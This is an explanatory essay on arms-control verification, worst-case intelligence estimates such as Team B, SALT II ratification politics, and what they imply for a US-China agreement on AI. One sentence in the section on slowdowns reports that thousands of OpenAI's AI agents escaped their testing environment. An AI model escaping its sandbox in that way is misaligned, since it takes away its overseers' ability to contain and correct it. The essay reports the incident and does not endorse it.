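Vaynman's opening example of risking is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That September, President Reagan and his advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate and how much verification to demand. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two sides signed the treaty in December, and Vaynman thinks their doubts probably helped.

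To test the theory more widely, Vaynman collected about 225 arms control agreements made since 1713. Such agreements are only slightly more common than wars between states. They include treaties that winners imposed on losers, such as Versailles, and bargains between equals. The book analyses these data and examines cases in detail, including agreements between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Egypt, according to a review on the publisher's page.

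The missile treaty also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of doubt. Gorbachev created uncertainty, but he also wanted different things from his predecessors and was already making concessions to prove it. Kydd's theory could therefore explain much of the same change, as could the less revealing inspections that Coe and Vaynman credited in their earlier work.

The United States and China fit the risking path better than the hedging one, since each expects the other to exploit it. If Vaynman is right, they would sign limits on AI only with intensive verification, most likely when a change of leadership made one of them less sure of its suspicions. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the next such change in Washington may come late given how fast AI is advancing.

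### American and Chinese readings of each other

American officials mostly describe China in terms that fit the deterrence model. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese AI laboratories of systematically extracting data from American competitors, probably with their government's knowledge. The practice, known as distillation, involves training one model on another's answers. China's commerce ministry defended it as normal in the industry and threatened to retaliate if Washington penalised Chinese firms. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) describes this exchange and also reports that American officials accuse China of sending spies to informal talks between academics and retired officials.

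Chinese officials are just as suspicious. The same article describes an essay from that month by China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, who accused "hostile forces" of spreading political rumours with AI-generated content. He also warned that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons.

Some people on both sides sound more like believers in the spiral model. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, spoke of "a growing need" for cooperation on AI, as quoted in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, thinks Americans expect other countries to behave as they would, and so assume that anyone who gets ahead will push them down. His remark appeared in Sputnik International's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a reprint from the Chinese state-run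 Global Times. Zhou meant it as a criticism, but he was attributing American policy to fear.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew on both models in his November speech. He warned that "our interests will not always coincide" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026), but he also wanted the new dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*). Misunderstanding is the main danger in a spiral, but talking does little to restrain a rival that knows exactly what it wants to take.

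Officials tailor their public statements to voters, allies and the other side's negotiators, so the statements are only rough evidence of what the officials believe and cannot be converted into a value of p.

### Are the two sides' aims irreconcilable?

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, gives a nearly pure version of the deterrence model. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order, while China and Russia are building up their forces to replace it and so won't accept any meaningful limits. He cites a long record of Soviet and Russian cheating, and points out that the largest build-up of Soviet missiles able to strike American forces came after the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In his view, friends can easily reach agreements but don't need them, and agreements between enemies are useless.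 He accepts regular discussions with rivals but opposes turning them into negotiations. American policy on AI in 2026, which allowed dialogue with China but ruled out global limits, came close to this position.

Trachtenberg writes about nuclear weapons, but his argument would apply to AI if China saw AI as a means of displacing the United States. The best reply is that hostile aims don't make an agreement worthless. Even if a rival is certain to try to cheat (p is 1), a state with g at 1 and h at 10 has a tolerance of 0.1, so it should still sign if the checks catch nine attempts out of ten. To rule out every agreement, Trachtenberg has to show that adequate checks are impossible or that even a working agreement would bring almost no benefit. The second claim is hard to believe where both sides face the same danger, such as an accidental war or an AI system that neither can control.

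The historical record is also more mixed than Trachtenberg suggests. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and still signed the missile treaty with it. Russia later violated the treaty, as Trachtenberg says, but by 1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it.

Another explanation for the recent lack of agreements is that leaders haven't thought the consequences of failing to agree serious enough to worry about, and that each side fears looking too eager and having to make concessions elsewhere as a result (Weisiger 2024, *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*). The danger of nuclear war became vivid to Cold War leaders only with the Cuban missile crisis. If Weisiger is right, a serious AI accident could make both governments more willing to negotiate without changing their aims. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, likewise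 said before the September summit that concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis".

*The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the United States can have a security interest in AI safety without trusting China or slowing its own development. That argument supports exchanges on safety, but a treaty with real limits would require more.

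### Is a slowdown a form of containment?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called in an essay for a global slowdown in AI development. He wanted the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). He also urged Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Chinese state media called the proposal a ploy to hold China back, and the Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook".

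The Chinese suspicion has a reasonable basis. ABC News reported that Amodei openly said the United States should slow China's progress. By one estimate, China has about a seventh of America's computing power, so it could also fear that equal limits would keep it in second place. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert, doubted that any American company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

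But a proposal can suit the leader and still reduce a danger to everyone. The US government also rejected the slowdown, which is odd if the proposal was an American plan to contain China. The experts in Sputnik International's reprint answer that supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to preserve American dominance. That may be true, but if calling for a slowdown and refusing one both count as containment, no American position could be evidence against the theory. An American who saw both Chinese cooperation and Chinese refusal as tricks would be making the same mistake.

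Some influential people in China also take the risks seriously for their own reasons. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not continuously improve themselves without human involvement. In September a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI disclosed that thousands of its AI agents had escaped their testing environment. Even the Global Times printed the argument that winning the race would not protect the winner (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

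Washington could test the Chinese theory by offering to cap American training runs first, letting Chinese inspectors check the cap, and leaving chip controls out of the proposal. A government interested only in containment would be unlikely to make that offer, so the offer would be a costly signal in Kydd's sense. Amodei's proposal could not send that signal because it combined a slowdown with tighter controls on China.

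## Team B and the use of worst-case estimates

In 1976 the US government gave secret intelligence about the Soviet Union to Team B, a group of outsiders who already believed in a strong form of the deterrence model. Their work is a well-documented example of worst-case estimation, in which analysts base their judgement on the most dangerous reading the evidence allows instead of the most likely one.

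### Why Washington asked for a second opinion

After the missile gap proved false, American forecasts of Soviet missile strength became too low. The 1964 National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint forecast, projected that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970. According to Garthoff, the true figure was 1,371. Even the Air Force, usually the most alarmed of the agencies, had predicted no more than 900.

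The agencies counted existing launchers accurately but misjudged Soviet intent. They assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and in the 1964 estimate they denied that it aimed to match the American force. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also wanted to deter an attack and was deploying more than 1,000 missiles for that purpose.

In the 1970s, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers that included the physicist Edward Teller, still thought the estimates were too low. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis". William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, resisted with the unanimous support of the agency chiefs. The board asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's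 *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

Bush and the board set up three panels, one each on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, defences against low-flying aircraft, and Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the third. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its members and advisers included the retired general Daniel Graham, the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze and the young official Paul Wolfowitz.

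The panel's report, declassified as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the organisers chose experts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The panel had twelve weeks with the data behind the official estimate to decide whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than that estimate allowed. At their first meeting, in August, the members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief", according to the minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976).

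On 2 December Team B's members discussed how to reach a wider audience. Pipes suggested publishing unclassified articles or using the Freedom of Information Act. Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would distort and discredit the report. Details had already leaked during the exercise, and on 26 December the New York Times ran a long story about it. The Senate committee could not determine who was responsible for the leaks.

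### From doctrine to hidden weapons

The panel began by inferring Soviet aims from Russia's long history of expansion, the Communist Party's reliance on force, and military writings that treated nuclear war as winnable. It took speeches to Soviet audiences literally, arguing that leaders who said things they didn't mean would confuse their own officials. It dismissed milder remarks to Westerners as attempts to influence foreign opinion. It concluded that the Soviet aim was "global Soviet hegemony".

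The panel admitted that Soviet leaders had been cautious and had backed down in confrontations with the United States, even when doing so humiliated them. This might have counted against its conclusion about Soviet aims, but the panel attributed their caution to military weakness and expected them to grow bolder as they grew stronger. That explanation was possible, but it meant that neither mild words nor cautious actions could weaken the panel's view.

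The panel then interpreted Soviet weapons in light of those aims. It saw Soviet shelters as part of a plan to fight a nuclear war and win it, though a country that had lost millions of people in an invasion might build shelters simply to limit the damage of another war. It even thought the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences helped the plan, because the treaty left American cities undefended while the Soviet Union went on building shelters.

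The Backfire bomber is the clearest example of this step. It could easily reach Europe and China, but would probably need refuelling in the air for most missions against the United States. The panel conceded that the Soviet Union had few tankers and that its Backfire crews had rarely practised refuelling. But every Backfire that American intelligence had seen carried refuelling equipment, and the Soviets seemed to be developing a new tanker. The panel also pointed out that the United States planned to refuel its own FB-111 bombers on the way to Soviet targets. It concluded that the Backfire might well be meant for both regional and intercontinental missions.

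The FB-111 comparison is odd coming from Team B, because its main complaint about the official estimates was "mirror-imaging", the assumption that a rival thinks as you do.

Finally, the panel treated missing evidence as a sign of possible concealment. American missile submarines were safe mainly because the Soviet navy couldn't find them in the open ocean, and according to the official estimate, it had little chance of learning to do so within ten years. The panel objected, with some reason, that the Soviets were investing heavily in ways to detect submarines without using sound, and that American analysts didn't fully understand the science. But nobody had seen a working system. The panel found this "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might "have, in fact, deployed some operational non-acoustic systems".

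Some members reasoned differently. In September the panel discussed whether Soviet missiles might fly on flatter paths, which would give the United States less warning. Wolfowitz remarked that the Soviets tended to conceal important capabilities. Jasper Welch, an Air Force general, replied that they had little to gain by concealing this one. Graham warned against pushing intelligence agencies "to prove the negative" and said the agencies could reasonably expect to detect any tests. Graham's approach was the soundest, because the absence of evidence means little until analysts have worked out how much evidence to expect.

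### What the panels predicted and what happened

The table compares some of the judgements of the three panels with the outcomes, most of which come from Garthoff.

| Subject | Team B's judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire production | Perhaps 500 aircraft by early 1984 | 235 |
| Backfire missions | Possibly both regional and intercontinental | Regional |
| Detecting submarines without sound | Possibly in service already, with more systems to follow | The threat never arose |
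| SS-20 medium-range missiles | Easy to convert to intercontinental range | None converted |
| Mobile missile defences | Could become significant | Never deployed |
| SS-18 and SS-19 missiles | More accurate than the official estimate | The panel put their accuracy too high |
| Low-altitude air defences | Might let only 10 to 15 per cent of American bombers through | Never tested in war, but ineffective in Garthoff's judgement |

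Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. This is a little harsh, because many of the panel's statements were only about what might happen. For example, he counts mobile missile defences as a failed prediction, but the panel wrote only that they "could" produce a significant capability. But the panel rarely said how likely it thought these developments were, so readers couldn't tell a remote danger from a probable one.

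Team B's broadest forecast was its least accurate. The panel thought that within ten years Soviet leaders might well expect to be strong enough to challenge the West directly. Ten years later, Gorbachev was calling for radical disarmament. The panel also saw no sign that the needs of the civilian economy were holding back Soviet strategic forces. CIA analysts later found that from 1976 the growth of Soviet military spending had slowed to about 2 per cent a year, and that weapons purchases had barely grown.

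The panels were right about some things. Official estimates of the Soviet missile build-up had been far too low, partly because analysts misunderstood Soviet aims. Estimates of Soviet missile accuracy had also been too low in the early 1970s, so the accuracy panel was correcting a real error, though it then went too far.

The official analysts later overestimated Soviet forces too. After Soviet missile tests in 1977 and 1978 went better than expected, they put the missiles' accuracy too high and did not discover the mistake until 1983. Every year from 1974 to 1986, they expected the Soviet Union to modernise its strategic forces faster than it did.

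### Judging the exercise

The CIA's internal review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (February 1977), found that the panel's alternative view of the Soviet Union was "asserted, not documented", but accepted much of the criticism of the agencies' methods. Analysts relied heavily on photographs and intercepted signals and made too little use of Soviet writings. The reviewers agreed that past estimates had suffered from mirror-imaging. They thought closer study of material available at the time could have shown that Soviet planners had abandoned a deterrence-only strategy in the mid-1960s.

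The reviewers also checked claims in several recent estimates about the balance between American and Soviet forces, and found reasonable support for only about half of them. They rejected the suggestion that analysts had played down the Soviet build-up to suit government policy. They argued that analysts had based the low forecasts of the 1960s on evidence about ageing missile designs, existing construction programmes and the demands of competing projects.

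The Senate committee declined to judge whose estimate was right. It thought outside review was legitimate, but said that the choice of members had "predetermined" the result on Soviet objectives. The two technical panels had done better because their members and the official analysts had really exchanged views. On objectives, the agencies had sent relatively junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents.

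Three senators added their own views. Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members, arguing that an exercise meant to find out why past estimates had been too low needed people who disagreed with those estimates. He said a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that judging the quality of an estimate requires asking whether it was accurate. He was right, and by his standard the objectives panel did badly. Gary Hart thought worst-case analysis was valuable but wanted the main estimate to describe what was likely to happen.

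Moynihan's defence works best if readers of a lawyer's brief also hear an equally strong case for the other side. But nobody assembled a panel to argue that Soviet aims were more modest than the agencies believed.

People still disagree about how much influence the exercise had. The National Institute for Public Policy, which published excerpts from the report in 2025, maintains that the exercise changed how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat and that mirror-imaging still distorts American views of adversaries. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Team B* (2012), calls it the turning point between estimates that were too low and ones that were too high. Garthoff sees little direct effect, because later estimates that moved towards Team B's position usually did so in response to new evidence. The timing of the Soviet tests supports Garthoff on missile accuracy.

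Krepon's main criticism is that the panel took military doctrine too literally. He quotes McGeorge Bundy, a former White House national security adviser, who wrote in 1969 that real leaders would see bringing even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their cities as a "catastrophic blunder". Soviet generals could sincerely plan to win a nuclear war that their political leaders would never be willing to start.

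### When no finding can reassure

Worst-case reasoning can lead a government to keep demanding more verification without ever being satisfied, but a government can use pessimistic estimates and still be persuaded by better checks. Suppose engineers think a set of checks would catch between 80 and 95 per cent of attempts to cheat. A prudent government might use the lower figure, which puts q, the chance that an attempt goes undetected, at 0.2. If it tolerates a q of at most 0.15, it refuses to sign. If better sensors then raise the range to between 90 and 97 per cent, the lower figure puts q at 0.1, and the government signs.

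Another government assumes that a clever rival will evade any sensor, so it keeps q at 1 whatever the engineers build. It would sign only a treaty that it would also sign without verification. It may still demand more inspections, even though none could satisfy it.

Analysts who treat a lack of evidence as a sign of guilt must also treat suspicious findings as a sign of innocence, which few people would accept. Suppose analysts see a 40 per cent chance that a rival has a secret programme. If the programme exists, they think a search would find nothing 90 per cent of the time, because the rival hides things well. If it doesn't exist, they think a search would find nothing only 60 per cent of the time, because innocent activity often looks suspicious. Their estimate should then rise to 50 per cent if the search finds nothing and fall to 14 per cent if it finds something suspicious. If their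 estimate would rise in both cases, they are not using the search result as evidence.

Silence can sometimes be good evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly suspected a secret weapons project. He had good reason to expect new papers if there was no such project, and seeing one would have reassured him.

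A useful test for a worst-case estimate is therefore to ask, before gathering evidence, what finding would lower it. Some of Team B's worries pass this test. The panel pointed out that an SS-20 under a cover looked the same as the longer-range SS-16, which could make a limit on intercontinental missiles hard to verify. Inspectors could have lowered that estimate by opening the covers and storage sheds. The panel also expected the Backfire's purpose to become clearer once more were in service. Even on submarine detection, it asked for a neutral scientific review, which might have found that the detection methods didn't work.

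The panel's view of Soviet aims is much harder to defend. The panel explained away both mild Soviet statements and cautious Soviet behaviour, and it saw arms control talks as a way for Moscow to gain an advantage. Soviet leaders could therefore have done very little to reassure it.

The reassuring estimates of the 1960s had the same fault. Analysts raised their forecasts as new launchers appeared, but for years they kept insisting that the Soviet Union did not want to match the American force. Team B rightly complained that some of these judgements were little more than "articles of faith", but it replaced them with a belief that was just as protected from contrary evidence.

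Assuming the worst can be unsafe too. Garthoff criticises Cold War analysts for treating the Soviet threat as fixed, when American policy could affect how many weapons the Soviet Union built. A government that refuses a treaty because of what a rival might hide should also make a worst-case estimate of what the rival would build without the treaty.

### Testing two claims about secret AI work

The same question applies to claims about China. In 2025, Alexandr Wang claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 banned Nvidia chips. His claim was about a company, not a secret state programme, but such a programme would also need chips that outsiders hadn't counted.

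Wang's claim passes the test because it specifies a number and a type of chip. It would be much less likely to be true if sales records showed that nearly all of Nvidia's H100 chips had gone elsewhere, or if an inspection of DeepSeek's data centres found only a few thousand.

The claim would stop being testable if its supporters explained every incomplete count by saying that DeepSeek had hidden the rest better. Even if Wang was right, he had shown only that a Chinese company could evade American export controls. It would take separate evidence to show whether Beijing would break a treaty it had signed itself.

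Choussat and Khoja, who proposed putting inspectors inside AI companies, come close to dismissing the danger because they expect a country's secret methods to leak to its rival before long. One should test an optimistic claim like this by asking what finding would raise the estimate of danger. If a leading laboratory kept an important method from its rivals for a year or two, that would count against their argument.

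Some evidence suggests that large organisations can keep basic facts about their work secret. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, public estimates of the compute used to train its models had typically been too high, so the true figures were not widely known. Foreign intelligence services may have known them, in which case the example doesn't show that a state could hide a large programme from its rivals. The Soviet biological weapons programme is stronger evidence, because the Soviet Union hid the programme's size for years despite its huge staff.

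Choussat and Khoja say that a large unexplained gap in their proposed count of chips would be a reason for alarm about hidden data centres. But they could not treat the absence of leaks as proof that no secret programme exists, because a very well-kept secret would also produce no leaks. An optimist who forgot this would be making the reverse of Team B's mistake about submarines.

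## Domestic hawks and the politics of ratification

The president, legislature, armed forces and intelligence agencies may disagree about how much undetected cheating their country can accept. Several of them can block a treaty, so in practice the state can tolerate only as much cheating as the least tolerant actor whose consent it needs.

Suppose an American president would accept a 30 per cent chance that a rival's cheating goes undetected, but the senator with the deciding vote would accept only 10 per cent. Inspections that miss 20 per cent of attempts would satisfy the president but not the senator, so ratification would fail. A foreign government that had dealt only with the president might think it had offered more than enough inspection.

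A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 vote, the outcome depends on the 67th most tolerant senator rather than the most suspicious one. If the share of cheating attempts that each senator would accept going undetected were spread evenly between 0 and 30 per cent, the 67th would accept about 10 per cent. Under simple majority rule, the 51st would decide, and would accept about 15 per cent. The two-thirds rule alone would then raise the share of attempts that inspectors must catch from 85 to 90 per cent.

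A senator may also benefit from seeing the president fail. Under the rule q* = g/(p · h), a senator with g = 1, p = 0.5 and h = 10 has a tolerance of 0.2. If defeating the president's treaty is worth 0.5 to her, her net gain from ratifying falls to 0.5 and her tolerance to 0.1. Her tolerance would also be 0.1, and she would vote the same way, if she had no partisan motive but was certain that the rival would try to cheat (p = 1). *The Ratification Premium*, a 2018 article by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, reaches a similar result with a formal model and concludes that partisanship and hawkishness are hard to tell apart in practice.

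### Who can block an agreement

A president can avoid the two-thirds rule with an executive agreement, but Congress may still have to pass laws to carry it out. Nixon submitted the SALT I missile limits this way, and Congress approved them by 88 to 2 in the Senate and 329 to 7 in the House. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, have no vote, but Kreps and colleagues consider their support necessary because of the signal it sends to senators. Senators also depend on intelligence officials to tell them what the country can detect.

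The U.S. government hasn't settled which officials would give that testimony on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) describes a gap between expertise and authority. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows more than any other agency about testing advanced models, but it can't regulate them. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The National Security Agency has much more influence, but it focuses mainly on intelligence and cyber operations.

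China's legislature formally ratifies treaties, but the Communist Party controls it, so any bargaining happens in private before a treaty gets there. According to the Asia Society, the officials who meet Americans may not control the institutions that matter most. The foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate, but they can't give orders to the army, the security services or the economic planners. He Lifeng, who held the September talks with Bessent, is responsible for finance and trade. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commissions for national security and cyberspace. The army tracks commercial AI through its own science commission.

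This shows who might object, but not how much American cheating any of them would accept or how much access they would give American inspectors. Xi could presumably overrule them all, though he would rely on their advice about what the inspectors might learn.

A deal can fail even if both leaders want it. Suppose each leader would accept a q of 0.2, but the deciding senator insists on at most 0.1 and the Chinese security services refuse any access that would bring q below 0.15. Then no inspection plan satisfies both the senator and the security services.

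### The fight over SALT II

President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,250 long-range missiles and bombers, and like SALT I it relied on national technical means. Carter's party controlled the Senate, but some Democratic senators were hawks. After the 1978 elections, a White House official calculated that Carter would need the votes of 20 of the 24 undecided senators to ratify the treaty.

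The Committee on the Present Danger, a bipartisan group of national security veterans, led much of the opposition. Paul Nitze, who had served on Team B, was one of its leading figures. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter in a book about him, describes two objections that would have stood even if the Soviets had complied perfectly. He thought the treaty left the Soviet Union with a dangerous advantage in throw-weight, the load its missiles could carry, and would weaken support for modernising American forces.

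The Committee's analyst Charles Kupperman did attack verification, in *The Battle Over Verification* (1979), a newspaper debate with Paul Bennett of the Union of Concerned Scientists. Kupperman pointed out that satellites couldn't see inside buildings or measure the range of a cruise missile. The United States had just lost the stations in Iran that monitored Soviet missile tests. The Soviet Union was encrypting its test signals and had obtained the manual for an advanced American spy satellite. American agencies had often misjudged Soviet forces.

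Bennett replied that silos, submarines and bombers were too big to hide. A new missile needed about two dozen test flights, which American radar in the Aleutian Islands could follow. If the Soviets tested a missile with several warheads, the treaty counted every launcher of that type as carrying them, so nobody had to look inside. He admitted that cruise missiles were hard to verify, but thought the Soviets were too far behind to exceed the limits before the treaty expired.

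The two sides also applied different standards. In *SALT II*, a paper for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio, Milburn and Watman (1979) called verification adequate if it made timely discovery likely enough to deter a significant violation. A new weapon had to pass through development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each stage, they calculated, the weapon had about a 6 per cent chance of escaping notice at all four. That assumes the chances are independent, which they might not be if a state was good at concealment. Kupperman wanted policy to prepare for the worst that was probable, a much harder standard to meet.

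Some of his warnings proved sound. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) recounts that the Soviet Union later violated SALT II by developing a new missile, the SS-25, and by encrypting test data. But American intelligence noticed both violations, so they are better evidence of Soviet bad faith than of weak monitoring.

Better monitoring wouldn't have won Kupperman over. He wrote that a bad agreement "does not cease to be a bad agreement by being wholly verifiable". Verification was a real worry for him, but it was also one more argument against a treaty he would have opposed anyway.

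Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom other senators trusted on military matters, also had some concerns about verification. His main demand was for the defence budget to grow by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, instead of the 3 per cent Carter had requested. More spending would not have helped detect a hidden missile, but it could have raised a sincere senator's tolerance, because a stronger country suffers less harm, h, if a rival cheats. Nunn's demand therefore doesn't show that his worries about verification were a pretext.

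Carter announced an increase of about 4 per cent on 12 December 1979. By then events were turning senators against the treaty. In August, a dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba had suggested an intelligence failure and drawn more attention to verification. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, and Carter withdrew the treaty from consideration. The invasion raised many senators' estimates of p, the chance that Moscow would try to cheat, and so lowered the q they could accept, even though it changed nothing that satellites could see in a missile field.

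It is uncertain whether the treaty could have passed earlier. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, thinks it would have passed in the second half of August. Edward Rowny, a general who had resigned from the American delegation just before the signing, recalled in an interview (*Edward L. Rowny*) that it had only about 55 votes, a dozen short. Rowny opposed the treaty, and neither man could test his estimate.

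Platt (1982), in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, blames much of SALT II's failure to win ratification on Carter's political management. Officials presented the treaty as a modest step towards a better one, which drew attention to its flaws and discouraged senators who wanted deeper cuts. Reagan had wanted to scrap the treaty, but by 1982 his administration was keeping to its terms even though it was unratified. This suggests that doubts about verification weren't enough to make the limits intolerable.

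### How technical doubt becomes a political weapon

Gallagher, whose history of the nuclear test ban talks runs from Eisenhower to Clinton, finds that American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement. Governments settled these disputes only provisionally, by slowly building coalitions among people with conflicting interests and ideas. A new evasion technique, even one that was difficult to use, could therefore reopen a question that scientists thought they had answered.

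Opponents of a treaty can use a real verification problem against it, as the dispute over muffling nuclear tests in underground cavities showed. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on talks to limit nuclear tests, goes further and accuses opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring as a fatal flaw. It argues that the feasibility of adequate verification was not the main obstacle to further limits.

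Secrecy also helps a treaty's opponents. Bennett complained in 1979 that classification rules had kept the government from credibly answering claims about SALT II. A critic can describe a possible evasion in a newspaper, while the official who knows how the United States would detect it may have to stay silent.

Daley expects similar fights over a limit on AI training runs. Some challenges to the detection standard would expose real defects. But a senator could also use the standard to write a "killer amendment", a change meant to make the treaty unacceptable to the other side. She might demand that inspectors be able to find any secret cluster of 1,000 chips, knowing that no existing method could do it.

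The Senate's record suggests that better verification sometimes wins votes and sometimes doesn't:

| Treaty | Means of verification | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban (signed 1974) | Strengthened in later talks | 98–0 in 1990 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (signed 1996) | A worldwide monitoring network and on-site inspections | 48–51 in 1999 |
| Moscow Treaty (signed 2002) | None of its own; relied on inspections under an older treaty | No votes against |
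| New START (signed 2010) | A newly negotiated inspection system | 71–26 in 2010 |

The Moscow Treaty and New START made similar cuts to American and Russian nuclear forces. Senator John Kerry called the lack of verification in the Moscow Treaty a "gaping hole", but the Senate narrowly rejected his attempt to strengthen it. New START had much better verification provisions but met much more opposition. This was partly because relations with Russia had worsened since its 2008 invasion of Georgia. The president's reputation probably also played a part, since George W. Bush signed the Moscow Treaty and Barack Obama signed New START.

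### Why hawks find it easier to make peace

Kreps and colleagues explain why a president's reputation matters. In their model, the president knows whether the rival will comply, but the deciding senator doesn't. A dovish president wants to cut arms anyway and might sign even if the rival would cheat. A hawkish president wouldn't, so the senator learns more about whether the rival will comply when a hawk signs.

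Suppose the senator thinks a treaty is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A hawkish president would sign 90 per cent of safe treaties and 10 per cent of unsafe ones, so once he signs, the chance that the treaty is unsafe falls to 10 per cent. A dovish president would sign 90 per cent of safe treaties and 70 per cent of unsafe ones, so his signature lowers the chance only to 44 per cent.

A dove can make up for this by winning the endorsement of a senator who is both hawkish and well informed. The senator can demand something in return, usually military spending that the treaty doesn't restrict. The endorsement is still informative after such a deal, because the senator would have demanded more to support an unsafe treaty. Kreps and colleagues call these extra concessions a "ratification premium".

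One study compares SALT I with SALT II, and the Moscow Treaty with New START, to test whether a president's reputation as a hawk or dove affects what he must concede to win ratification. Nixon promised new weapons alongside SALT I, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said that the administration was "determined to do" this "anyway". For New START, Obama offered $80 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons, then raised this to about $85 billion. He courted Senator Jon Kyl in at least thirty exchanges, but Kyl still withdrew his support, and Obama had to find another Republican endorser. Four treaties are too few to separate the effect of a president's reputation from everything else that changed, but the difference in concessions is large.

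Experiments on voters isolate the effect of reputation better. Mattes and Weeks (2018) surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017 about a fictional president facing a tense rivalry with China in 2027. Respondents read a randomly assigned description of him as either a hawk or a dove. Half then read that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled exercises there, and the other half read that he had kept the existing policy.

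Conciliation raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by only 12. If China then exploited the gesture, both presidents lost support, but the dove lost more. If China responded with friendship, respondents rewarded the hawk and still penalised the dove. They had more confidence that a hawk's gesture served the national interest, and they came to see him as a moderate. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) conclude from a series of such experiments that hawks are better placed at home to begin a reconciliation.

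The scenario included no treaty or inspections, and the respondents were voters, not senators. The findings support the claim that reputation affects trust, but they can't show how much less verification the Senate would demand from a hawk.

Trump might therefore win support for an AI treaty more easily than a president known for seeking compromise with China. But in the model, a sufficiently hawkish president signs no treaty, and in 2026 Trump objected to slowing AI at all. A hawkish reputation reassures Americans, but it could also make Beijing suspect a trick.

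### What voters want

Voters tend to support arms control in general more than any particular treaty. Between 1977 and 1979, Harris polls found that 67 to 80 per cent of Americans favoured a new agreement to limit nuclear weapons. In NBC News and Associated Press polls collected by Platt, support for SALT II itself fell quickly once people heard the arguments, from 72 per cent in favour and 19 per cent against in April 1979 to 43 per cent in favour and 50 per cent against by September. Many people knew very little about the treaty, and in one January 1979 poll a large majority couldn't name the countries involved in the talks.

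A poll asking Americans whether they would like an AI agreement with China would be a poor guide to the fate of an actual treaty, because respondents would answer before anyone had explained what Chinese inspectors might see or how China might cheat. General attitudes to force are no better a guide. In a March 2026 YouGov survey, 38 per cent of Americans described themselves as doves and 20 per cent as hawks, yet in Mattes and Weeks's experiment conciliation was unpopular whoever tried it.

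Voters may also pay too little attention to decide the matter. Just before the New START vote, 83 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had heard little or nothing about the treaty. That leaves more influence to the few senators, officials and campaign groups who follow the details.

### Do hawks or secrets do the damage?

In Daley's feedback loop, domestic opposition and the fear of spying strengthen each other. Suppose China first offers data centre records that would leave q at 0.1. Its security services then realise that the network records would reveal which sites do military work and withhold them, which raises q to 0.2. American opponents cite the gap and persuade the deciding senator, who would once have accepted 0.15, to insist on 0.1. Meeting that standard requires inspectors to visit the sites, where they would learn more than from the records. The security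 services become more worried and offer less.

Better AI can speed up this process, because a government also has to consider what its rival might learn from stored records with future software. It will then restrict access based on the worst case, while the other side asks for more data to make up for what is missing.

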